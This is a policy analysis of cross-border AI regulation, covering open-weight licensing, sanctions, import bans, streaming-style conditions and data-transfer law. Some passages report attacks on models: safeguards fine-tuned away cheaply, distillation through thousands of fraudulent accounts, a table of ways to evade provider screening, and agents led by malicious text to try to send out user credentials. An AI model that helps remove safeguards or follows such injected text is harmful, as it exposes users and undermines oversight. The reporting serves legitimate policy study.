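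The Chinese government could stop a Chinese release much more easily than a foreign government could. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness" but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. For now, China's decision probably matters most for the supply of strong open models.

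Refusing an open release also has drawbacks for countries that cannot train their own models. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that limits without a supervised alternative push users towards foreign providers and unofficial copies, where regulators see less. Gomes also notes that people can remove a closed model's safeguards if its provider lets customers train it further. In one experiment, ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to do this to an OpenAI model. The comparison with open models is only partly fair, because OpenAI can still close a customer's account.

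### A licence that could survive in court

Ben Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. This seems prudent, because the system would have a chance of surviving if courts later hold that weights are speech, and the government would lose only some freedom of action if they do not.

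American law already has a model for such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The Supreme Court required the censor to decide within a short, fixed time. A censor that wanted to ban a film had to go to court and prove its case, and the court had to rule promptly. The majority in Bernstein's case found the encryption rules unconstitutional largely because they lacked these safeguards.

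For open weights, the system might require a lab to give government testers any model above a set threshold before publishing it. The testers would have 30 days to check for named dangers, such as the ability to break into computer systems unaided. If they found none, the lab could publish. To block the release, the government would have to sue, and the lab would have to wait for the ruling. The June order against Anthropic had none of these features.

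The difficulty is that film censors and judges could watch the film, while a judge who had to rule within weeks on a model's hacking ability would depend on expert evidence, some of it secret, and might defer to the government, as the judge did in Karn's case. The harms of the two possible mistakes are also more unequal than with films, because a wrongly blocked model loses some months of a short commercial life, while a wrongly released one stays public. This is a reason to let the government hold back the release until the court has ruled, but not to let it do so indefinitely.

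### Which points of control are left

Joe Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

The lab's decision to publish is the most obvious point of control, because one known company still holds the only copies. If a frontier lab never publishes its best model, a licence rule can still govern where the lab sends the file, and security requirements can make theft harder. Control in either case depends on the lab being in a country that wants to control it.

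After release, a government can mostly control only the hardware. K3 is too large for ordinary computers, so a government that controls advanced chips has some influence over who can run it at scale. That influence is weaker for smaller models. Gomes points out that developers and users already publish compressed versions of open models that run on consumer machines. Chip licensing would also not detect the removal of a model's safeguards, which Gomes says can take a few dozen training examples and only minutes.

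Gomes would build the control into the chips, so that the hardware could verify what it was running and refuse or limit large jobs that lacked approval. Gomes thinks this would probably need an international body comparable to the one that inspects nuclear sites. The control would not affect chips that people already own.

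## Sanctions on AI providers and users

Unlike export licences, which mostly depend on the item, sanctions depend on who the other party is, so a lab has to check its customers as well as its products.

### What a listing does

In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of people and companies whose property is "blocked". A bank that holds a listed person's money must freeze it and tell OFAC. Americans, American companies and anyone inside the United States may not sell services to a listed person, pay them or accept services from them. A company that is not on the list is also blocked if listed persons own half of it or more. In Cuba, Iran, North Korea and parts of occupied Ukraine, the bans apply to almost everyone. Most of these programmes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), whose blocking powers survived the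 Supreme Court's tariff ruling.

As with export controls, a provider can be civilly liable for violating sanctions by mistake. The maximum penalty per violation is about $378,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. A lab that sold a sanctioned firm $100,000 of queries over a year and billed it monthly could in theory face twelve penalties, totaling up to about $4.5 million.

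Either country in the test cases can impose sanctions, with different results:

| | A lists the firm in B | B lists the lab in A |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted case | The lab must refuse the firm | The firm may not pay the lab, or use even a free account |
| Local-server case | The lab may not serve the firm through its subsidiary | B freezes the subsidiary's accounts and servers, with the weights on them |
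| Download case | The lab has no customer to refuse | Unsettled |

### The EU's ban on AI services to Russia

The EU has barred Russian organisations as a group from AI services, rather than only naming individual companies. Article 5n of Regulation 833/2014 has prohibited providing various business services to Russia since 2022. The 19th sanctions package, announced on 23 October 2025 in the European Commission's *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia* (2025), added AI to the article. The clause covers "access to models or to platforms for their training, fine-tuning and inference" and has applied since 25 November 2025.

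The Commission explains the clause in a set of questions and answers, *Provision of Services* (2026). The clause covers hosted models that write text or code, generate images, translate or transcribe. It also covers platforms on which a customer trains a model, adapts one with its own data or uploads one to run. A companion clause bans renting out AI chips, supercomputers and quantum computers.

The ban applies to EU citizens anywhere and to companies established in the EU, including those with Russian owners. It doesn't cover an American lab selling from California, but it does cover the lab's Irish subsidiary and a French engineer on its staff in San Francisco. An EU lab that served Russian companies through a subsidiary in a third country could be supplying them indirectly, which is also illegal.

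The ban covers services to the Russian government and to organisations established in Russia, including their foreign branches. It does not cover a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary unless the service actually benefits the Russian parent. Private individuals are also not covered, so a student in Moscow may subscribe to a European chatbot that her employer may not buy. If she used it at work, her employer might be receiving the service indirectly, but the provider could hardly detect this. A free account for a Russian company is presumably illegal too, since the Commission treats unpaid legal advice the same way as paid advice.

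National authorities can permit exceptions, including for:

- humanitarian work, and civil society groups that promote democracy or human rights;
- critical energy supplies, civil nuclear projects, and systems that protect health and safety;
- Russian companies that EU or partner-country firms own or jointly control;
- Russian nationals' contributions to international open-source projects, where the service is strictly necessary for them.

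The authorities must decide case by case, and a permit from one member state is not valid in another. A German lab with a Dutch subsidiary may need two permits. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* added managed security services to Article 5n in April 2026 and did not change the AI clause.

Publishing open weights is probably still legal. On its own, the phrase "access to models" could include a download, but the Commission describes a service in which the provider hosts the model and the customer manages nothing. On that reading, a Russian company can download a French open-weight model but may not rent European machines to run it. The ban probably had little effect on Russian companies when it began, because the leading American labs already refused Russian customers and Chinese open models were free.

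### The exemption for informational materials

IEEPA's exception for "informational materials" could matter a great deal for AI. Since 1988 the president has had no power under IEEPA to restrict their import or export, even indirectly, because Congress did not want sanctions to stop the trade in books and films. The exemption covers materials in any format, whether or not the trade is commercial. The statute gives a non-exhaustive list of examples, including publications, films, photographs, artworks and news wire feeds.

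TikTok relied on the exemption in 2020. President Trump had ordered a ban on dealings with its parent, ByteDance, and the Commerce Department implemented the order through five prohibitions. The first would have removed the app from American app stores on the night of 27 September. Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked that prohibition the same day in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020).

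The government argued that it had only banned contracts between businesses and had not touched what users sent one another. Nichols answered that the ban's purpose was to reduce the number of American users to zero, so it at least indirectly regulated their videos, photographs and news. The government also warned that this reading would leave the president unable to act while foreign adversaries dominated American data services. Nichols thought there was "something to this argument" but found no support for it in the statute. He also relied on an exemption for personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

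TikTok creators won a similar case in Pennsylvania, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *TikTok Creators Win Injunction Halting Trump Administration TikTok Ban* (2021) reports. That court objected that the government had ignored the word "indirectly", which Congress inserted deliberately, in a passage quoted in ASIL's *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?* In December Nichols blocked the remaining prohibitions. President Biden withdrew the order in 2021, before any appeals court had ruled on the exemption.

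The exemption seems to favour downloads over hosted access. A chatbot's answers are text, so they look like informational materials, but OFAC's rules exclude material "not fully created and in existence" at the date of the transaction, and an answer does not exist until the customer asks for it. Nichols found that this exclusion could not justify banning TikTok, because users often post videos they have already made. The exclusion fits hosted AI much better, but Nichols did not decide whether courts should defer to it, and a court might reject it.

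Published weights do exist before anyone downloads them. OFAC also excludes software that is subject to the EAR, but published weights are not, so that exclusion would cover only closed weights. The main argument against exempting open weights is that people don't read, watch or listen to them, as they do everything on Congress's list. A court might see a model file as a machine. A president could probably use IEEPA to stop Americans from paying for a foreign chatbot, but a ban on downloading foreign weights would be much easier to challenge.

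### Is a published model anyone's property?

IEEPA lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, an appeals court considered whether public software that nobody controls is property.

The software was Tornado Cash, which pools deposits of cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily trace who withdrew what. It runs as smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that execute automatically. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen funds, and OFAC put it on the sanctions list in August 2022. Six users sued. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the district court gave "heightened deference" to OFAC's definition of property and ruled for the government.

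The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed on 26 November 2024 (Levin, McDonald and colleagues, *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*), refusing to defer to OFAC. According to 600 Camp's *What is “property”?* (2024), the court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody could own the Tornado Cash contracts at issue because nobody, not even the people who wrote them, could change or remove them. The ruling does not protect all smart contracts. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) distinguishes the Tornado Cash contracts from those that an operator can still update or disconnect. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025.

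Open weights resemble those contracts in that the developer cannot recall or alter copies that other people hold. But each copy sits on a machine that somebody owns, and its holder can delete it. Moonshot also claims a right to exclude people through its licence for Kimi K3, which sets a condition for large hosts. Tornado Cash's developers had given up that right. A court could accept *Van Loon* and still find that K3 is property in which Moonshot has an interest.

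The argument is stronger for models with looser licences. In November 2025 Sberbank, a Russian bank that the United States has blocked since 2022, published its GigaChat 3 models under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use and requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Sberbank therefore keeps few rights over the models. If copyright does not protect weights, which lawyers still dispute, it may keep none that the United States could block.

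An American who downloaded GigaChat 3 could rely on both *Van Loon* and the exemption for informational materials. Neither argument is certain to work, and *Van Loon* binds only the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A site that hosts the file would have a weaker defence, because it also provides an account to Sberbank, a listed bank, and a court may treat that as a service separate from the file. An American engineer who helped Sberbank improve the model would have almost no defence, because OFAC's rules do not exempt work that enhances informational materials.

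*Van Loon* did not protect the software's developers either. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, a developer of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on whether he had conspired to violate sanctions.

### How providers check their users

To comply with sanctions, a provider of hosted models must know who its customers are. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of countries where their services are available, and both lists leave out China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Sanctions only partly explain these exclusions. China's exclusion is mostly company policy, since no American sanctions programme forbids selling a subscription to an ordinary shop in Shanghai.

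Providers have four main ways to check a customer:

| What the provider checks | How a customer gets round it |
|---|---|
| Location, from the network address | A virtual private network |
| Payment, from the country of the card or bank | A foreign card, or a reseller that accepts local money |
| Identity, from a phone number or official document | A borrowed, bought or forged identity |
| Ownership, from company records | A new company abroad with stand-in shareholders |

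In April 2025 OpenAI began asking API customers for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would refuse to serve companies anywhere in the world if firms from excluded countries own more than half of them. This is similar to OFAC's ownership rule, except that the owner does not need to be on a sanctions list.

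Resellers weaken these checks because the lab sees only the reseller's account. Microsoft had this problem with ordinary software. In 2023 it agreed to pay OFAC about $3 million over 1,339 apparent violations, many of which involved Russian customers who bought through other companies. Microsoft often did not know who the final customers were, and its screening missed some names in Cyrillic. Resellers can also have different policies from the lab. When OpenAI cut off API traffic from China in July 2024, Microsoft said its business customers there could still use OpenAI's models through its cloud.

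False accounts are a bigger problem. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer. According to Anthropic, the labs bought access from proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' queries with those of ordinary customers.

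A provider can catch such a campaign by looking for many accounts that ask similar questions, pay in the same way or grow at the same time. But this requires closely monitoring every customer's queries, and a patient customer can spread the work over more accounts and several providers. Screening works best against customers who want a contract, an invoice and technical support in their own name. A bank on the sanctions list can probably get answers from an American model, but it can hardly rely for its business on an account that the provider may close at any time.

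### Sanctions for copying by mass querying

The February accusations led to proposals to punish this kind of distillation. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models, and wrote that the administration would explore ways to hold them accountable. The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, sponsored by Representative Bill Huizenga. The bill would have the government identify foreign companies that extract key features of closed American models, and would allow sanctions against them.

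The committee's vote is an early step. Like the Remote Access Security Act, the bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends.

The president can already put people who steal trade secrets through hacking on the sanctions list under a 2015 executive order. Mass querying of an AI model does not fit that order well. A lab that lies about its identity breaks the provider's terms of service, but the provider sends it the answers and charges for them, so they are hard to call stolen secrets. A law that defined the forbidden conduct would solve this problem.

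The definition would be difficult to write. Researchers send models thousands of questions to test them, and many developers have permission to train small models on the answers of large ones. The government would also have to prove who was behind the accounts. If a lab bought a set of answers from a broker, it might never have queried the American model itself.

Sanctions would hurt a lab such as Moonshot mainly by cutting it off from American customers, banks and cloud companies. American hosts large enough to need Moonshot's permission to sell K3 could no longer pay Moonshot. Smaller hosts owe Moonshot nothing, so they might argue that they have no dealings with it. Copies of K3 already downloaded would keep working, and Moonshot could still publish new models from China.

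## Import bans and conditions on foreign services: apps, streaming and AI

A country cannot stop Moonshot from publishing a model in China, but it can forbid its own companies to sell, host or use it. Governments that shut out a foreign digital service rarely do so through customs. They give orders to local companies that supply or carry it, such as a subsidiary, an app store or a network operator, or they stop buying it themselves.

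### Banning sales and updates

In June 2024 the United States banned the antivirus software of Kaspersky, a Russian company with more than 400 million users worldwide. It relied on a 2019 executive order under IEEPA that lets the Commerce Department prohibit dealings in information technology from companies that a "foreign adversary" controls or can direct.

The case took almost three years. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), the Justice Department referred it to Commerce in August 2021, and Commerce sent Kaspersky a provisional decision in October 2023. The bureau was mainly concerned that Russian law obliges the company to help the security services, and that antivirus software can read everything on a computer. Kaspersky could also install malicious code or hold back updates from chosen customers. It offered to change its American operations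 and staffing, but the bureau thought this would do little as long as engineers in Russia could still reach the systems.

From 20 July 2024, Kaspersky could not sign new American customers. From 29 September, it could no longer send updates to existing ones, and nobody in the United States could resell its software or build it into another product. People who kept using the software faced no penalty, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024). The ban on updates made a penalty largely unnecessary, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates on new viruses.

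A similar order would work well in the hosted case. The lab would have to stop serving customers in B, and most of the bureau's reasoning about Kaspersky would apply to a Chinese chatbot whose queries go to servers in China. That reasoning applies much less well to Kimi K3 on an American company's servers, because Moonshot doesn't see those queries and can neither push an update nor withhold one that the model needs to keep working. The remaining concern is that a developer could train hidden behaviour into a model, which is possible but harder to demonstrate than access to a customer's files.

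The executive order also requires a foreign interest in the property. Kaspersky's software met this condition because a Russian company held the rights to it. Moonshot's licence probably gives it such an interest in K3, but a model released with almost no conditions raises the same doubt as the Tornado Cash contracts about whether such an interest exists.

The ban on integration is the most useful part of the precedent for open models, because it binds Americans who resell the product. Applied to K3, it could stop American hosts from selling access to the model and software companies from building on it, even if Moonshot had no dealings with them. Commerce would need to know which products contained K3, and private copies would keep working.

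The Commerce Department may not be the agency to try this. In *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept*, trade lawyer Jeydel argues that recent rules from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, raise serious questions about the future of the Commerce office that banned Kaspersky.

### App stores and hosting companies

Congress took another route against TikTok in April 2024, passing a law that gave the app's Chinese parent, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell it. If ByteDance did not sell by then, app stores could not distribute or update TikTok in the United States, and hosting companies could not support it. The penalty was up to $5,000 per user, or as much as $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users.

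The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on 17 January 2025. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny, as the appeals court had done for encryption code in Junger's case. The Court held that the government's interest in keeping China from collecting data on 170 million people was enough to justify the law. It did not rely on the government's other argument, that China might manipulate what Americans saw.

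That reasoning would support a similar law against a hosted Chinese chatbot, whose users often enter more sensitive information than they post on TikTok. It would not support a ban on Chinese open-weight models that run in the United States and send no data to China. The government would need another justification for that ban, such as hidden security flaws. If it argued that the models spread Chinese propaganda, a court would probably treat the ban as a restriction on content and apply a much stricter test.

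The TikTok law does not cover most chatbots. Apart from ByteDance's own apps, it covers only apps that have more than a million monthly users and let users see content made by other users. A private conversation with a model does not meet the second condition, although a feature for sharing conversations might.

Apple and Google removed TikTok when the law took effect, and the service went offline for about half a day. President Trump, who took office the next day, told the Justice Department not to enforce the law. The app returned to both stores in February, more than three weeks after its removal, once the attorney general had assured the companies in writing that they would face no liability. Trump extended the pause in enforcement several times, until a group led by American investors took over the US business in January 2026 and left ByteDance with just under 20%.

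### Blocking at the network

When a service has no local office and ignores orders, a government can tell network operators to block it. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court had the social network X blocked, which had refused to suspend accounts and had no legal representative in the country. Anyone who used a virtual private network to reach X risked a fine of R$50,000 a day, roughly $9,000.

In September, X briefly came back for many Brazilians because it had begun routing its traffic through Cloudflare. Many other sites share Cloudflare's addresses, so blocking them would have cut off those sites too. Cloudflare helped the authorities separate the traffic, and the block resumed. X then named a representative and paid fines of about R$28 million, and the court lifted the block on 8 October.

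In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia used the same method against a chatbot. They blocked Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Both restored access within about three weeks, after xAI promised safeguards. As in Brazil, the governments used the block to make the provider negotiate.

In the hosted case, a block would stop most businesses in B, because few would build their customer service on a connection that their own government has forbidden. A model that the lab also sells through a large cloud company would be much harder to block, because the cloud's addresses serve thousands of other customers. When Russia tried to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018, it cut off millions of Amazon and Google addresses, and Telegram kept working.

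To stop downloads, B would have to block the site that hosts the file. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, but Chinese developers get the same models from mirror sites.

### Refusing to buy

A government can decide what its own staff may use without passing a new law. Within weeks of the Chinese company DeepSeek's sudden success in January 2025, Taiwan and Australia banned its products from government systems, several South Korean ministries blocked them on their computers, and Texas became the first American state to forbid them on official devices. The Czech government followed in July. Privacy regulators acted against DeepSeek separately, on different grounds.

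Bans on using foreign AI services on government devices are easy to enforce because the state owns the devices and employs the users. They also carry little risk at the WTO, since the main market-opening obligations in GATS don't apply to services that governments buy for their own use. Most of these bans targeted DeepSeek's app and website, which send data to China. Officials could avoid sending data there by using DeepSeek's open weights through a domestic cloud company, but some early bans left it unclear whether this was allowed.

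American restrictions have shifted from apps to models. The defence policy act signed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to remove models made by DeepSeek or its owner, High-Flyer, and bars contractors from using them on Pentagon contracts. A June 2025 bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would cover every federal agency. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that an agency would need approval from Congress and the White House budget office to use AI from a company like DeepSeek. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes purchasing bans, technical defences and support for American competitors as Washington's substitute for a general ban.

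### Approval before launch

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China, including those offered from abroad. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before launch. In practice, these requirements cover any general chatbot. The internet regulator can have a foreign service blocked if it does not comply.

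A technical standard of February 2024 describes the tests. The provider must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a second set of at least 500 questions that it should not answer. To catch models that refuse too much, a third set contains harmless questions, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. Unacceptable content includes fraud, discrimination and material that undermines the political system.

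By the end of 2024, China's regulator had accepted 302 services, and no American model is known to have been among them. In February 2025, Alibaba's chairman confirmed that Apple, which uses ChatGPT on iPhones elsewhere, had chosen Alibaba as a partner for China.

Under the 2024 standard, companies that built a public service on someone else's base model also had to use one that had been filed. This is the only measure here that clearly applied to foreign open weights. A Chinese company could download an American model, but it could not lawfully use it in a public chatbot unless the model had been filed. The rule worked because the company offering the chatbot was in China and needed permission anyway. The measures don't cover companies that use a model only internally, so the firm in the download case would have nothing to file.

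### What streaming companies agreed to

Streaming is the best precedent for letting a foreign service in on conditions. Netflix can serve a country without an office there, as a lab can in the hosted case, and it earns subscription money from local customers. Several governments have required such companies to support local film and television:

| | Requirement | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| EU | European works must make up at least 30% of the catalogue and get prominent display | On-demand services, except small ones |
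| France, since 2021 | Invest 20–25% of French revenue in European and French works | Larger subscription services, including those based abroad |
| Canada, from September 2024 | Pay 5% of Canadian revenue, mostly into funds for local content | Services with at least C$25 million of Canadian revenue and no tie to a Canadian broadcaster |
| Australia, since January 2026 | Spend 10% of local programme spending, or 7.5% of local revenue, on new Australian programmes | Video services with at least a million Australian subscribers |

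The EU directive leaves investment duties to member states, and lets them charge a service based in another member state only on the revenue it earns from their own audience. Netflix, Disney+ and Amazon signed agreements with the French regulator in December 2021, but Netflix and Disney challenged a later decree increasing the duty in French-speaking Belgium at the country's Constitutional Court. The decree raises the duty in steps to as much as 9.5% of local revenue.

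Canada's broadcasting regulator set its 5% rate in June 2024 under the Online Streaming Act and expected it to raise about C$200 million a year. Amazon, Apple and Spotify appealed. The Motion Picture Association's Canadian arm, which represents Netflix among others, objected separately to the 1.5% portion for local news, which its members do not make. In December 2024 the Federal Court of Appeal suspended the payments while it considered the case, which it heard in June 2025.

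American officials treat these rules as trade barriers. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada exempts Canadian cultural policy but lets the United States retaliate with measures of equal commercial effect. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, named the Online Streaming Act among the problems Canada would have to address before the agreement's 2026 review. Australia delayed its rule, planned for 2024, partly over worries about its own trade agreement with the United States. Trump's film tariff proposal, whatever its legal defects, came from the same dispute over where studios spend their money.

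### Conditions for a hosted model

A lab with paying customers in B is in much the same position as Netflix. If it had 500 customers there, each paying $100,000 a year, it would owe $2.5 million of its $50 million revenue at Canada's rate, and would have to spend $3.75 million locally under Australia's revenue test. B could direct the money to text in its own language or to testing models for local uses. Unlike a digital services tax, a spending duty benefits the lab, because a model that handles the local language better will sell better there.

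A quota is harder to apply to AI. Netflix can offer a different catalogue in each country at little cost, but a lab usually trains one model for the whole world, and a model has no catalogue to measure. A rule that 30% of training data must be European would be expensive to follow and nearly impossible for outsiders to check.

Some laws already set conditions for admitting foreign AI. The EU's AI Act requires a non-EU developer to appoint a representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market, and the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model that breaks the rules. Openly licensed models are exempt from the duty to appoint a representative unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign providers to name a domestic agent.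 Brazil's dispute with X suggests that governments want such an agent because they need a local address for orders and fines.

A lab may also leave a market, as a streaming company may, and its customers could lose more. Meta did something similar in 2024, when it withheld its image-handling Llama models from the EU and blamed unclear European rules. Because the weights were open, Meta could withhold them only through a licence that gave no rights to people and companies based in the EU. A European who downloaded a copy elsewhere would have broken the licence, but the model would still have run.

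### A model with no supplier to order

In November 2026 two Republican chairmen in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report's examples show why neither the Kaspersky ban nor the streaming rules fit models that companies download.

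Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash told the committees that they had no contract with any Chinese developer and had paid them nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A ban on buying from Alibaba would therefore not affect Airbnb's assistant, and Alibaba could not switch the assistant off if Washington ordered it to.

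Two days before the report came out, Airbnb said its AI work runs "overwhelmingly on US-origin models", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. IANS reports that the committees themselves think user data is much less likely to go straight to China when the models run on American servers. This weakens the case for treating Qwen like Kaspersky, whose access to data was the main problem.

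The third example is Composer 2, the main model in Anysphere's Cursor code editor. Anysphere built it on a base model from Moonshot and sold it under its own name. The public learned of Moonshot's role only after an independent developer identified the base model. The ban on Kaspersky's software also covered other companies' products that contained it. But Kaspersky knew who those companies were because it needed contracts with them, while Moonshot may not know who has built on its weights.

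The chairmen compare the situation with Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap equipment spread through rural American phone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is fair about why companies adopt the models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the committees' figures that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading repository over a year, and that six of them ranked above the best American open model. The comparison is less convincing about the cost of removal, because replacing a model doesn't require physical work on network equipment. DoorDash had 25 families of Chinese models in significant use and said it could replace most of them almost immediately, though one built into a larger system could take up to six months.

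The investigation's other main concern is what the models can do. The chairmen report that the newest open model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, can build complete cyberattacks by itself, and that anyone can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. They also describe breaches at several large South Korean banks, where the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. These dangers are serious, but rules on what American companies may use, including conditions on federal contracts, would do little about them because they would not bind the hackers.

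The chairmen's 12 recommendations include an American programme for open models, a standard for tracing a model's origin, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models a product contains for buyers (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The recommendations would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. According to Bot Mutiny, the ban would also cover federal systems and include a narrow waiver process.

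The proposal's effect depends largely on how Congress defines contract work. As Smalley and IANS describe it, the chairmen's proposal covers only work done under the contract, so a consulting firm could keep Qwen in its own customer service but not use it to write a report for the Treasury. A 2018 law on Huawei equipment is broader. It bars federal agencies from signing contracts with a company that uses the equipment as a substantial part of any system, even one unrelated to its government work. A similar rule for Chinese models would push most large American companies to give them up altogether, because so many of those companies sell to the government.

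Even the narrower rule would be hard for an honest contractor to follow. If its programmers write software for an agency in an editor that runs on a model like Composer 2, the contractor would wrongly certify that it uses no Chinese AI until someone revealed the base model. The ban therefore needs the bill of materials, because without it the ban would mostly catch companies that already disclose what they use. But the bill of materials relies on each developer in the chain to tell the truth about a file that carries no reliable mark of origin.

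The administration has been more cautious. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, officials have discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The officials hope to discourage the practice without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. Like the chairmen's proposals, the requirement would fall on the American company that runs the model.

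## Data-transfer rules and the trade clauses that limit them

Governments that kept DeepSeek off official devices mostly objected to data leaving the country. A query sends the customer's prompt and any attached documents to the provider's servers, so a firm that buys inference from abroad also exports data. Rules on sending personal data abroad therefore apply to much of hosted AI, although legislators wrote them with payroll files and customer databases in mind.

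### One prompt under EU law

Suppose in the hosted case A is the United States, B is Germany and the firm is an insurer. An employee pastes a letter from a customer, Anna Weber, about her back operation into the model and asks for a summary. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), this is a transfer, because a company subject to the regulation is sending personal data to a separate company outside the EU. If the insurer removed everything that could identify Weber, the GDPR would no longer apply to the letter, but a letter about one person's operation is hard to anonymise.

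The simplest legal basis for the transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. The Commission's decision for the United States, adopted on 10 July 2023, covers only companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. If the lab has joined, the insurer needs no further safeguard for the transfer.

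The EU's Court of Justice struck down two earlier data-transfer arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, after complaints by the Austrian activist Max Schrems about American surveillance. The EU's General Court upheld the current one, the Data Privacy Framework, in September 2025 (Wery 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). But in 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the framework against American companies, can no longer be independent of the president. Schrems's privacy group, noyb, expects major consequences for transfers (*US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*), and in July he announced a lawsuit (Rath 2026, *Datentransfers in die USA*). American and European officials said in November that the ruling did not threaten the framework (Duball 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved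 by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*), though the Commission was also confident in 2016 about the arrangement that the court struck down in 2020.

If the lab has not joined the framework, or the framework is no longer valid, the insurer and the lab can sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses. In them, the lab promises to protect the data, to challenge unlawful government demands for it, and to pass it on only under equivalent terms. If the lab computes the answer in country C, the terms must cover that step too. Since the 2020 ruling, the insurer must also check whether the law in country A allows the lab to keep its promises, and add safeguards if it doesn't.

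The usual supplementary safeguard is encryption with a key that stays in the EU. This works for stored backups but not for ordinary inference, because the model has to process the prompt unencrypted. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, could not think of a technical measure that would protect data when a cloud provider needs it in readable form in a country whose authorities have excessive powers of access. A contract alone would therefore not justify sending Weber's letter to such a country. The maximum fine for an unlawful transfer is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

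If Weber instead types the same text into the chatbot at home, there is no transfer under the Board's guidelines, because the foreign company collects the data directly from the person concerned. The GDPR still applies to a lab that offers its service to people in the EU, except for the chapter on transfers. According to Shoosmiths' *DeepSeek and personal data transfers to China*, a company that formally adopts the DeepSeek app brings the transfers within data protection law, and needs a risk assessment and safeguards.

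### Local servers and downloads

In the local-server case, Weber's letter stays in Germany as long as nobody abroad can open it, because remote access counts as a transfer. In 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data, and ordered it to stop the transfers. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026) reports that the regulator was reconsidering that ban in June. The lab's subsidiary in B must therefore keep the parent's engineers out of its logs or justify their access as it would any other transfer.

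When a firm downloads a model and runs it itself, no prompt leaves the firm. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, agrees that running DeepSeek's models on one's own machines ends the flow of data to China, but warns that weaknesses in the weights remain. He cites tests that a US government centre ran on local copies. Malicious text led agents using the most robust DeepSeek model to try to send out users' login details in 37% of cases, compared with an average of 4% for the American models. A firm that runs a model locally can therefore still lose data abroad, but to an attacker rather than the developer.

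### The orders against DeepSeek

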